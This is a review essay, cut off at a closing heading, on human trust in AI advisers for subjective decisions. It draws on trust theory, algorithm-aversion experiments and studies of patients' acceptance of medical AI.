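# Trust in AI Teammates for Subjective Decisions, Especially in Healthcare

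## What trust in an AI teammate means, and what makes a decision subjective

Trust in an AI teammate is how much a person expects an artificial intelligence system that shares their work to help them when the result is uncertain and they stand to lose if it goes wrong. Much of the early research concerned autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controllers, whose failures eventually become visible. AI systems now also advise on questions where failure is harder to see. For example, a physician may ask one which treatment suits a patient, and two good physicians may answer that question differently. It is then unclear what well-placed trust in the system would mean.

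### Trust, reliance and acceptance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The agent may be a machine or another person. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US review of the field, opens its chapter on trust with the same definition.

In earlier research on organisations, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Both definitions require something to be at stake. According to *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025), a situation without risk involves confidence rather than trust on the 1995 model. But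 an attitude differs from a willingness, since a patient can think highly of a surgeon and still not want the operation.

In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, and reliance is the behaviour of following the machine's advice or letting it act. The two often occur together, but an operator who trusts an automatic controller may have no time to switch it on, and an overworked operator may rely on a controller they do not much trust. Acceptance, which differs from both, is the willingness to have AI used for a given task at all. A patient may accept AI for reading an X-ray and refuse it for choosing a drug without knowing anything about either system.

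Lee and See called trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capabilities, and undertrust, which they called distrust, falls short of them. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See also asked how specific trust is, meaning whether a person trusts one function of a machine or all of it. This matters in medicine because one AI system may both describe a scan and recommend a treatment, and a good record at describing scans is weak evidence that its recommendations are good.

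Mayer, Davis and Schoorman named ability, integrity and benevolence as what people base trust on. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, point out that benevolence makes little sense for machines, which lack intentions, and that Lee and See therefore adapted the list for automation as performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended.

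### Teammate or tool

McGrath and colleagues say a human-AI team needs at least one human and one autonomous machine agent that share an objective, have complementary abilities, and depend on each other's work. They also require the collaboration to last beyond a single exchange, with each side responding to the other's feedback. Software that only prints a risk score for a physician is therefore a tool. A system that follows a patient's record, proposes a change of dose, and revises the plan after the physician objects is much closer to being a teammate, because it has its own role in a shared task and neither party can finish the work without the other.

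Researchers use the label far more loosely than this. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers into five types of team and doubted that findings carry over from one type to another. In one of the papers, a person and an AI used facial recognition to decide who could enter a restricted building. In another, two people and an AI photographed targets from the air. According to *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), nearly half of the literature that Hughes and Habli reviewed concerned an "assistant" arrangement, in which one human always starts the exchange and the AI responds.

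Researchers disagree about whether current AI systems count as teammates. Samu, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate or Tool?*, reviewed 24 works on decision support and concluded that the systems remain largely passive. Those works date from 2023 to 2025, and many tested a fixed interface in a single session, so they are weak evidence about newer systems. Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, argue that AI agents are already joining clinical teams and that clinicians must practise working with them, though their opening example, in which operating theatre staff disagree with an AI's suggestion, is set in 2030.

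Others disagree about whether the word "teammate" does harm. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reviews the case made by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who wants designers to stop talking about teammates and build "supertools", because treating an AI as a partner blurs who is responsible. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), on military systems, takes a middle position. It argues that AI systems are not agents, but that their handlers should treat them as teammates in the way dog handlers treat working dogs, while staying in charge and answerable for the outcome. Whether an AI is a teammate seems to depend largely on how the work is arranged rather than on the model, so the same AI could be a tool on one ward and something like a teammate on the next.

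### One patient, three questions

Hughes and Habli's classification separates "defined" problems, which have predetermined correct answers, from "ill-defined" ones, which do not. Real decisions range between the two, and a single patient's care can involve the whole range. Suppose a chest scan shows a shadow on a patient's lung.

Checking a scan for a mass is an objective task because it has a reference answer, meaning an independently established correct answer against which anyone's decision can be scored. Further scans or surgery will usually provide that answer.

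Whether to biopsy a lung mass now or wait and scan again depends partly on facts, such as how likely a mass of that size is to be cancer and how often the needle causes a collapsed lung. The physician also has to weigh a late diagnosis against an unnecessary procedure, and competent physicians can agree on every figure and still disagree about what to do.

The question of what risk a patient wants to run is at the subjective end of the scale, because the best answer depends on the patient's own values. An adviser can get it wrong by misjudging what the patient cares about, but no specialist has the correct answer.

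Even decisions at the objective end are not perfectly objective, because someone has to establish the reference answer. In medicine, this is often the answer that two experts agree on.

### Calibration where an answer exists

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 clinicians at a hospital in Seoul each diagnosed 100 endoscope images of the ear. For each image, they chose mainly between chronic otitis media (visible as a hole in the eardrum), otitis media with effusion (fluid behind the eardrum) and neither. Three months later, they read the same images again with the AI's diagnosis shown. In 499 of the 1,300 pairs of readings, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's.

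| What the clinician did | Final diagnosis correct | Final diagnosis wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's diagnosis | 379 | 16 | 395 |
| Rejected the AI's diagnosis | 33 | 71 | 104 |

In the top row, clinicians took good advice in 379 cases and bad advice in 16, which is what overtrust would lead to. In 33 cases, they rejected a wrong diagnosis and made the correct one.

The 71 cases could include some in which both the clinician and the AI were wrong, because there were three possible diagnoses. The AI's main diagnosis was correct for 95 of the 100 images, so across 13 clinicians it was wrong in 65 readings. The 16 bad acceptances and 33 good rejections account for 49 of those, leaving at most 16 among the 71. The clinician therefore rejected a correct AI diagnosis in at least 55 of the 71 cases.

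So these clinicians lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. Even with the AI's help, none of the three groups matched its 95% accuracy. The otology professors reached 89.7%, the senior residents 93.8% and the junior residents 86.6%. The junior residents did worst of the three groups when they rejected the AI's advice, and were right in only 8 of 48 such cases, compared with 11 of 26 for the professors.

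These counts measure reliance. Yi and colleagues did not ask anyone how much they trusted the system, and calibrated trust is at most a plausible reason why someone's answers would fall in the right cells. The AI also did not cause every change of mind. In 33 readings, a clinician who had first been correct and agreed with the AI gave a wrong answer the second time, so some diagnoses evidently change over three months anyway. The reference answer was the diagnosis two otologists agreed on, and the researchers excluded every image on which the two differed. This made scoring possible but removed the cases where judgment matters most.

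The same table for the biopsy decision might cover 499 disagreements between physicians and an AI over whether to biopsy now or wait. We could fill in the totals on the right by counting how often the physicians gave way, but we couldn't fill in the two middle columns, which we need to count overtrust and undertrust. If a physician accepts the AI's advice to wait and the mass turns out to be cancer six months later, waiting may still have been the better choice, given what was known and how much the patient feared the needle. Nobody can see how the other choice would have gone. A panel of specialists could vote on each case, but the columns would then have to read "agreed with the panel" and "disagreed with the panel", and the panel has no special authority on what risk the patient wants to run.

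### Does trust matter more when nobody can check?

A clinician who works with the ear AI for a year can find out how often it is right. In Lee and See's terms, she can base her trust on performance and has little need to consider the designers' intentions. Subjective decisions produce no such record, so she has to rely on process (whether the system weighs complications the way this patient would) and purpose (whether someone tuned it with other goals in mind). *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* (Sagona, Dai and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility of decision-support tools that favour cheaper treatments for the sake of hospital efficiency. Unlike a missed fracture, which tends to come to light, a slight bias towards cheaper care might never be noticed.

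Trust arguably matters more in subjective decisions because the user cannot check the answer and so has to judge the adviser, including its competence and the aims and values behind its advice. Lee and See wrote more generally that trust guides reliance when a complete understanding of the machine is impractical and no procedure covers the situation. They had complexity in mind rather than values, so the argument here extends theirs. A National Academies committee came closer to it when it warned that people may distrust an AI system that performs well, because the system acts on information they do not have and its goals no longer match theirs.

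There is some direct evidence that people consider the values behind advice as well as the advice itself. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to measure what 121 people valued, then gave them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. The first recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values, the second matched those values only in its recommendation, and the third only in its reasons. When participants chose whom to ask for advice, they picked the third most often, in 40% of choices, even though it recommended the opposite of what their values favoured.

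That preference weakened when Park and colleagues asked about using the advisers for new tasks. Participants also became warier as the AI's role grew. They opted for no adviser in 12% of choices when the task was consultation, and in 38% when the adviser would act on their behalf. The choices were all hypothetical, and none were medical. Park and colleagues also inferred the "favoured" option from questionnaire scores, so some participants may have preferred the other one from the start.

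The 38% raises the objection that people should rely on AI less, not trust it more, when its advice is hard to check. Someone who cannot check a stranger's investment tip, for example, does well to keep their money. Wrong advice can do harm, and experiments have found that people trust algorithms less for subjective tasks, perhaps rightly.

The objection is right about reliance, but it does not fully answer the argument. Trust matters more in the sense that more depends on it, and low trust can lead a physician to refuse the advice. A physician with a reference answer can check the output of an AI she distrusts, but without one, her distrust may be the only thing that protects the patient from bad advice. The objection does rule out treating higher trust as a goal in itself. If calibrated trust is trust that matches reliability, and nobody can measure reliability for the part of a decision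 that rests on values, then nobody can show that raising trust there is an improvement. It is probably sensible to split the decision, so that the AI's figures on cancer and collapsed lungs are checked against the evidence and the physician and patient decide how to weigh them. This shrinks the uncheckable part but does not remove it, since somebody still chose which figures to present.

Calibrating trust does not always improve a team's performance, even when a decision has a correct answer. The National Academies cite mixed results, and note that calibration makes no difference when the person and the machine tend to succeed and fail on the same cases.

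### Can anyone trust an AI at all?

Some philosophers, including Hatherley (2020) in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argue that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. In Hatherley's example, a burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to do so when he plans a break-in, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her. By contrast, a patient in chronic pain who goes back to his GP of 15 years trusts the GP. On several well-known accounts, this is because the GP is motivated by goodwill towards the patient, or cares about his interests because they are his. On others, it is because trusting someone means holding that they ought to do what they are trusted to do. An AI system has no motives, and it makes no sense to blame it when a patient dies of a missed diagnosis. Hatherley also worries that if AI comes to outperform doctors and doctors defer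 to it, patients will depend on something that cannot return their trust.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, also concludes that we can rely on AI but not trust it, using the different test of whether it can betray us. A friend who gives away a secret betrays us, but AI, like a lift that breaks down, can only disappoint us. AI does satisfy what philosophers call the rational account of trust, which defines trusting as predicting that someone will perform, but Ryan thinks this account describes reliance rather than trust. Ryan also fears that calling AI trustworthy lets its makers avoid their responsibility. The argument still allows for trust in the people and organisations behind a system.

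Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, reply that trust in medical AI makes sense once we stop assuming that trust can exist only between humans. *Trust in Medical AI* (2025) develops a similar idea, with one notion of trust between humans and another between humans and AI, which share a core of reliance, risk and adherence to ethical principles. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, argues that even if Hatherley is right about the concept, it matters little, because people mostly care that the system's outputs are accurate and consistent. Mainz compares complaining that the system has no goodwill to complaining that a vintage sports car does not love its owner back. Mainz also denies that trust creates obligations by itself. For example, if a patient trusts a doctor to hide from his wife a treatment that could save his life, that doesn't mean the doctor ought to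 hide it.

Mainz's reply works well for the ear images, where "accurate" has a clear meaning, but much less well for the biopsy, which has no reference answer to measure accuracy against. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) cites the philosophers Durán and Pozzi for the view that trust requires something beyond reliable knowledge, such as goodwill or moral commitment. In a subjective decision, that extra element is close to what the patient wants to know about.

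Part of the disagreement is about the word "trust". Neither Hatherley nor Ryan denies that people have the attitude Lee and See described, and a questionnaire can measure that attitude whether or not we call it trust. But the objection does show that questions about aims and values should go to the people responsible for the AI. Lee and See's "purpose" always meant the designers' purpose, and Sagona and colleagues observe that many patients never deal with the AI directly and have to trust their clinicians to use it wisely. A patient can fairly ask whose interests the biopsy advice serves, and the developer, the hospital and the physician should answer.

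## Dating advice: people trust algorithms less for subjective tasks

The best-known experiments on whether people trust computers less with matters of judgment come from marketing research and concern dating, films and share prices rather than medicine. In these studies, "algorithm" means any set of steps that a computer follows to perform a task, so the term covers AI systems as well as simple formulas.

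Researchers call it algorithm aversion when people prefer a human to an algorithm that performs at least as well, and algorithm appreciation when people prefer the algorithm. There is evidence for both. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) describes an early experiment on aversion in which people saw an algorithm make mistakes in forecasting how well MBA applicants would do. They then preferred to rely on humans, even when this led to worse forecasts. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person. Weight means how far someone moves their own estimate towards the advice, so a person who guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Collins, in *Algorithm aversion*, notes that this appreciation weakened when the alternative was the participant's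 own estimate. Experienced forecasters also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) concluded that people trust and use algorithms less when a task seems subjective. They ran four online studies with over 1,400 participants and two field studies with over 56,000.

### Twenty-six tasks and four advertisements

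Castelo and colleagues called a task objective if it involves measurable facts, and subjective if it is open to interpretation and based on opinion or intuition. In one online study, participants rated their trust in either a human expert or an algorithm on a 100-point scale for 26 tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music. People trusted the human more on 20 of the 26 tasks (77%), according to *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026), a later study of language models that used the same tasks. *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), Castelo and colleagues' summary for marketing managers, gives data analysis and directions as examples of very objective tasks for which people thought the algorithm superior. It gives hiring employees and recommending romantic partners as examples of very subjective tasks for which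 people thought the algorithm inferior.

These ratings measure how objective a task seems to people, not whether it has a reference answer. In the ranking that Bo and colleagues reproduce, predicting whether an offender will reoffend is rated as more subjective than playing the piano, although the prediction can later be checked. Recommending a treatment for a disease ranks near the objective end, above predicting the weather. So people may not see a treatment decision as subjective, even though the best treatment can depend on what a patient values. They may still distrust an algorithm's advice on it, because Castelo and colleagues also found that people are less willing to trust algorithms when the stakes are high, and they give treating a disease as an example.

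In one field study, Castelo and colleagues measured behaviour by placing four advertisements on Facebook, each offering either dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1% of people clicked on the human version, about four times the 0.5% who clicked on the algorithm's. For financial advice, the figures were 1.8% and 1.6%, which Boston University reports as no difference.

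This is a large gap, and the people who produced it did not know they were in an experiment. But a click shows curiosity about an offer, which is closer to acceptance than to trust or reliance, and nobody recorded whether the people who clicked took any advice. Facebook's software also helps decide who sees an advertisement, so the four audiences may have differed. The gap does not strictly count as algorithm aversion either, because that would require the algorithm to be at least as good a matchmaker as the human, and "as good" is hard to define here.

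### The same task, described differently

Dating and finance differ in many ways besides how subjective they seem. Castelo and colleagues therefore kept the task the same and changed its description. In the second field study, they advertised algorithmic dating advice in two versions. One only offered the advice, and the other added that studies show "objective, quantifiable data is the best way to choose who to date". The second version drew more clicks. In online studies, people also thought algorithms more reliable for recommending films and romantic partners after reading that quantitative analysis helps with those choices.

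In another experiment, Castelo and colleagues asked people to use an algorithm's prediction of a stock index. Some read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. To make the algorithm seem more human-like, the researchers also had half the participants read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions.

| Description of the task | Reliance, ordinary algorithm | Reliance, human-like algorithm |
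|---|---|---|
| Prices depend on numbers | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Prices depend on feelings | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Describing the market as emotional roughly halved people's reliance on the ordinary algorithm, but made little difference when they had read about algorithms that paint and compose. Participants relied less on the ordinary algorithm just because the task sounded subjective, even though the future value of a stock index is a fact that anyone can look up later.

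### Doubting the algorithm or disliking it

People might avoid an algorithmic matchmaker because they think it would choose badly, or because they feel uneasy about letting a machine choose. Castelo and colleagues considered both causes and found that people think machines are capable of logic but not emotion or intuition, and so expect them to do badly at tasks that humans approach with feeling. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises their result as showing that discomfort also mattered, but that belief in the algorithm's effectiveness had a stronger influence on willingness to rely on it.

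Evidence that an algorithm performs well can correct a mistaken belief about it, but gives someone who simply dislikes algorithms no reason to change their mind. Castelo and colleagues found, however, that people are less convinced by such evidence when a task seems subjective. This may be reasonable, since whether an algorithm outperforms human matchmakers depends on how someone defines a good match.

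Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, turned the two causes into a model. A person judges a piece of work after learning whether a human or an algorithm produced it, and can see its quality only imperfectly. In simplified notation, the human's advantage is:

advantage = w × (believed human ability − believed algorithm ability) + (distaste for algorithms − distaste for humans)

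The weight w equals p / (p + s), where p is how precise the person's prior expectation of quality is and s is how precisely they can judge the work. Suppose someone believes humans are 10 points better than algorithms. If p and s are equal, w is one half and the human gets a 5-point advantage. If the work is easy to judge, so that s is nine times p, w falls to one tenth and the advantage falls to 1 point. A distaste for algorithms worth 3 points adds 3 points to the human's advantage in both cases.

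The model therefore suggests a way to test why people favour humans. If they do so only when quality is hard to judge, the cause is their beliefs about ability. If they do so equally when quality is easy to judge, the cause is distaste for algorithms. The model also expresses mathematically the earlier point that trust matters more when people cannot check the advice.

Antoniou ran this test in March 2025 with 349 people in the UK. Each participant judged whether five answers to economic questions were correct and earned £0.50 for each accurate judgment. Some believed the answers came from academic economists, some believed they came from AI chatbots, and a control group learned nothing about the source. Participants with the same questions saw the same five answers, three right and two wrong. The objective questions had a clear mathematical answer, while the subjective ones required judgment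 about policy, such as a mayor's plan to deal with rising rents.

Antoniou scored each participant by subtracting the number of answers they judged wrong from the number they judged right, so scores could range from −5 to 5. Scores for answers labelled as coming from economists were 0.26 higher than for those labelled as coming from chatbots on the subjective questions, and 0.12 lower on the objective questions. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there was no sign of aversion for the model to explain.

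This null result has several limitations. Antoniou calculated that the experiment had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small-to-moderate effect. The subjective questions were hard to judge, but each had one correct answer, which Antoniou took from a consensus of at least 70% of academic economists, so they did not depend on personal preferences the way choosing a partner does. The participants also marked finished answers instead of choosing an adviser, and Antoniou suggests that aversion may appear mainly when people hand over a decision and might regret it.

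Antoniou also asked participants how far they would trust an algorithm or a human with six tasks, using questions modelled on those of Castelo and colleagues. Participants' average ratings did not significantly predict how favourably they judged the chatbots' answers, but their response to a single question about whether algorithms make accurate decisions did. Trust ratings for hypothetical tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how people judge an algorithm's actual work.

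### When people can watch the partner work

People rating a task on a list have to imagine how an algorithm would perform. In *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners*, Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada (2022) instead showed participants in Japan a partner's answer to each problem before they gave their own. Some participants did mental arithmetic with two-digit numbers, and others decided which of five emotions a face in a photograph showed. In both tasks, the partner was an AI, a human or a social robot. The partner answered the first 12 problems correctly, the next 12 incorrectly and the last 12 correctly. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 before they started and after every four problems. The researchers analyzed data from 156 of the 258 people they recruited, 26 for each combination of task and partner.

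Before starting, people trusted the AI more than the human for arithmetic, but not for recognising emotions, as Castelo and colleagues' account predicts. After their partner had given 12 correct answers, people trusted the AI more than the human overall, with no sign that the difference depended on the task. Trust in the robot was mostly between the two. When the partner began to make mistakes, trust in the AI seems to have dropped more than trust in the human.

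This fits the view that people doubt algorithms on emotional tasks largely because they think algorithms are bad at them, and that they revise this belief after seeing an algorithm get things right. But reading emotions from photographs is more an emotional task than a subjective one, because the researchers had a correct label for each face. Someone whose AI recommends a romantic partner or a treatment never sees 12 correct answers in a row, and may have little to go on besides their initial belief. The comparison between AI and human teammates is also imperfect, because participants thought the AI was working alongside them in real time while the human had answered the problems earlier.

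### Dating again, six years later

In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) argued that earlier experiments had often told people less about the algorithm than about the human. They gave their own participants the same information about both. In their dating experiment, 210 people imagined that a human expert or an algorithm would pick someone for them to go on a date with. The description of each adviser stated whether its matches were 75% or 95% accurate and whether the user would have the final say. Participants then rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

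The average was 3.5, slightly on the human side of the midpoint of 4. This preference had a Cohen's d of −0.23. Cohen's d measures a difference in standard deviations, and negative values here mean that people favour the human. Two similar experiments on investing, one with real money, found no significant preference.

Who had the final say mattered much more than whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm. When only the algorithm left the decision to the user, the average rose to 5.55, and when only the human did, it fell to 2.22. In the dating experiment, the final say had a somewhat larger effect than accuracy. Investors cared mainly about profit, and the final say made no significant difference once real money was at stake. Perhaps people care more about keeping control of a decision when the result depends on their own taste than when a higher number is better for everyone. If so,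 a patient might be happy to hear an AI's treatment suggestion but refuse to let it decide.

It is less clear what participants thought a "95% accurate" dating match meant. The figure makes a subjective task look as if it has a correct answer. People may have preferred the more accurate adviser because they took the number at face value, so their preference does not show that accuracy scores can determine whom someone should date.

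*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) found a similarly small average preference for humans (d = −0.21) in a larger body of research, combining 440 effects from experiments with 76,142 people over two decades. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of a human would be higher than a random rating of an AI about 56% of the time. Reactions varied widely. People responded most negatively to robots and other AI with a body, and more negatively in transport and public safety than in business.

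Zehnle and colleagues also found that the aversion has shrunk over time, to nearly zero in the most recent years. The change was clearest in people's judgments of performance and competence. We would expect this if much of the aversion came from doubts about ability, since AI has become far more capable and many people have now used it. The effects were also smaller in more realistic studies, so some of the aversion in earlier work may come from the artificial way researchers asked about it. The Facebook experiment was realistic and still found a large gap, but it took place before chatbots were in common use.

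### Capability and personalization

People tend to think AI does subjective tasks badly, and they tend to want to be treated as individuals when a task is subjective. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) bases its Capability–Personalization Framework on these two features. The framework predicts that people prefer AI only if they think it more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment. Otherwise, they prefer a human.

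To test this, the researchers pooled over 160 studies with more than 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. Coders rated each kind of decision on both features, and the researchers compared people's preferences across the four combinations. The table gives Cohen's d from Qin and colleagues' supplementary analyses, with eight outliers removed. A positive number means people preferred AI.

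| | No need for personal treatment | Need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable than humans | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI does not seem more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

Forecasting a product's sales belongs in the top left. MIT Sloan gives diagnosing skin cancer and recommending films as examples for the top right, where AI performs at least as well as people but many still want a human. Diagnosing skin cancer is an objective task in the ordinary sense, since laboratory tests can establish whether a mole is cancerous, so how objective a task is cannot alone explain why patients hesitate. A more likely reason is uniqueness neglect, patients' worry that an AI will overlook what is particular to them.

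Qin and colleagues also tested an explanation much closer to that of Castelo and colleagues. Thirteen coders rated 93 kinds of decision for how much logical reasoning and how much emotion they involve. Neither rating helped identify the tasks for which people prefer AI. Emotion made almost no difference once the researchers accounted for capability. Where AI seemed more capable than humans, the average preference was 0.07 for less emotional tasks and 0.18 for more emotional ones. Where it didn't, the figures were −0.53 and −0.50.

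I would not treat this as proof that subjectivity is irrelevant, and neither logic nor emotion is quite the same thing as subjectivity.

The studies being compared differed in many other ways, and preferences varied widely within each of the four groups. The studies include Castelo and colleagues' own experiments, so the comparison is not a fully independent check on those experiments. Because all the articles date from 2022 or earlier, they provide little evidence about chatbots that can ask people what they want before giving advice.

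The two accounts can be reconciled. Castelo and colleagues showed that people rely on algorithms less when a task is made to sound subjective, and the stock index experiment is good evidence that this effect is causal. But they traced the effect largely to people's belief that algorithms lack the necessary abilities, which is the factor Qin and colleagues call capability. People therefore probably treat "subjective" as a cue that an algorithm will be bad at the task or will ignore who they are, and not as a separate reason for distrust. An experiment that varied subjectivity while holding both beliefs constant could settle the matter, but none of those described here did so.

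If this is right, the label "subjective" is a poor guide to where people will accept AI in medicine. MIT Sloan points out that a recruiter may regard sorting CVs as impersonal while the applicants see it as very personal. Similarly, a physician might see choosing a blood pressure drug as applying a guideline, while the patient thinks of the side effects they had last time. The two could disagree about using AI for the same decision, which is one reason to study patients and clinicians separately.

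### Higher trust or better-founded trust?

Castelo and colleagues recommend describing tasks as more objective and algorithms as more human-like, so that more people will use the algorithms. MIT Sloan similarly suggests that organisations could try to reduce the perceived need for personalization. Both recommendations assume that people trust algorithms too little. This may be true of sales forecasts, but describing an AI differently does not make it more reliable.

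In the stock index experiment, reliance was 0.41 under one description and 0.22 under the other, although the task was the same. The two levels cannot both have been right for the same algorithm. The passage about art and music is harder still to defend. It raised reliance, but an algorithm's ability to compose a song is no evidence that it can predict share prices.

A description can improve calibration if it is true and relevant. For example, someone who wrongly believes that an algorithm cannot help with film recommendations learns something from hearing that data on past viewing predicts what people enjoy. The dating advertisement could have done the same if its claim about data was correct and the service used such data well, but the people who clicked had no way to know whether either was true.

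If an AI bases its estimate of the cancer risk from the lung mass in the previous section on thousands of earlier scans, it would be fair to tell the patient so. Calling the whole choice between a biopsy and waiting "data-driven" would probably also make the advice more acceptable, but it would hide that the choice depends partly on how the patient feels about the risks. A patient who then asked to discuss those feelings with a doctor would not be showing algorithm aversion.

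## Patients: trust in medical AI and in the physician who uses it

In 2019, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge published nine studies on whether people accept medical care from a machine, including help with stress, skin cancer screening, emergency triage and heart surgery. They proposed uniqueness neglect as the reason people often do not. Their 2020 paper, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, restated these findings in reply to two critics who thought an encouraging result had gone unnoticed.

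### What people gave up to have a human

Participants in the 2019 studies were less likely to use a service when a machine provided it than when a comparable human did. They would also pay more to switch from an AI to an equally accurate human than to switch the other way.

Three of the experiments varied how accurate the provider was. Participants compared provider X, a human, with provider Y, who was another human for some participants and a computer for the rest. The researchers told them that Y's record was equal to X's, slightly better or much better. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7, where anything above 4 meant they preferred Y. The table gives the average answers when Y was a computer with the better record.

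| Service | AI slightly better | AI much better |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Emergency triage | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Pacemaker implant | 5.25 | 5.48 |

All six averages are above 4. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) concluded in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* that people had embraced the AI whenever it was better than the human. Longoni and colleagues replied that they had never claimed otherwise, only that people preferred a superior AI less strongly than they preferred an equally superior human. They call the decision compensatory, meaning that a strength in one respect can make up for a weakness in another.

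The two readings are compatible. Pezzo and Beckstead also note that the data showed no interaction between accuracy and type of provider. A better accuracy record therefore seems to have helped the AI about as much as it helped a human provider, but the AI started from a lower level.

Another of the 2019 studies gave a rough estimate of how much lower that starting point is. Participants chose repeatedly among three providers who differed in type, accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and cost ($20, $40 or $60), and the researchers used these choices to calculate how much each feature mattered. Being a machine had a value of −29.78 and accuracy a value of 26.54. Longoni and colleagues interpreted this as provider type mattering most, with accuracy close behind, but that ranking depends on the units. If 26.54 is the value of a three-point step in accuracy, a machine could make up for not being human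 by being about 3.4 percentage points more accurate. If it is the value of a single point, about 1.1 points would be enough. Participants also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 52.23 for provider type, so if preferences were normally distributed, more than a quarter of people would have favoured the machine at equal accuracy and cost.

All of these trade-offs depend on a stated record of performance, so they may not apply to subjective decisions, which produce no such record.

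### Why people resisted

*Patients Are Resistant to Medical AI and Prefer Human Medical Providers*, from NYU Stern, reports that participants saw AI care as standardized and therefore as neglecting their individual needs. In support of this explanation, Longoni and colleagues found that people who saw themselves as more unique resisted AI more, and they linked the resistance statistically to the worry about being overlooked. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalized, when participants were choosing for someone else, and when the AI only supported a physician who made the decision.

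The personalized description is probably the best evidence, because the researchers told participants that the human and the AI were equally accurate. The other two results have more than one explanation. People may care less about who treats a stranger, and a physician who keeps the decision can also catch errors and be held accountable for them.

Uniqueness neglect can be a sensible worry because a stated accuracy is an average. An AI that is right for 90% of patients may do much worse for someone with an unusual combination of illnesses. The concern is stronger when the best choice depends on what the patient wants. The evidence for uniqueness as a cause of distrust is not entirely consistent. *Effects of algorithm accuracy, convenience, and sense of uniqueness on choice* (Pezzo, Brooks and Beckstead, 2021) studied people with a suspicious mole who could queue for a doctor or use an AI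 device at once, and different measures of how unique people felt gave different results.

*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) found that people also resist medical AI partly because they see it as a black box and wrongly believe they understand how human doctors decide.

Gong, Tang and Peng (2024), in *The effect of subjective understanding on patients’ trust in AI*, found the same pattern for a task that leaves little room for uniqueness. They asked 200 patients at a hospital in western China whether a pharmacist or a robot should mix the drugs for their drip. Although the patients learned that the two performed equally well and were both free, 93.5% chose the pharmacist. On a 7-point scale, their trust averaged 5.07 for pharmacists and 3.95 for robots.

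In a follow-up with 130 people online, participants felt they understood the pharmacist's work better than the robot's (5.24 against 4.41 out of 7). On three multiple-choice questions about how the work is done, those asked about pharmacists averaged 1.14 correct answers and those asked about robots 0.95, both close to the 1 expected from guessing. Explaining the process to patients raised both their sense of understanding and their trust in the robot. This suggests that patients' trust in a doctor's treatment decision rests partly on feeling that they know how the doctor reached it.

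The 2019 participants were mostly imagining machines they had never used. In later studies, resistance has depended heavily on what the researchers offered. In *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (2023), a US experiment, 52.9% of people chose a human doctor and 47.1% an AI clinic. Hearing that studies had proven the AI more accurate than specialists multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.48, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 60%. A recommendation from their own doctor multiplied the odds by 1.25, and a promise that the clinic would listen to their preferences, values and goals multiplied them by 1.27, though human staff were to do the listening. The Chinese patients had no such reasons to choose the robot, and even a mild preference for a human doctor can produce a very lopsided choice when nothing offsets it.

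### When the physician uses the AI

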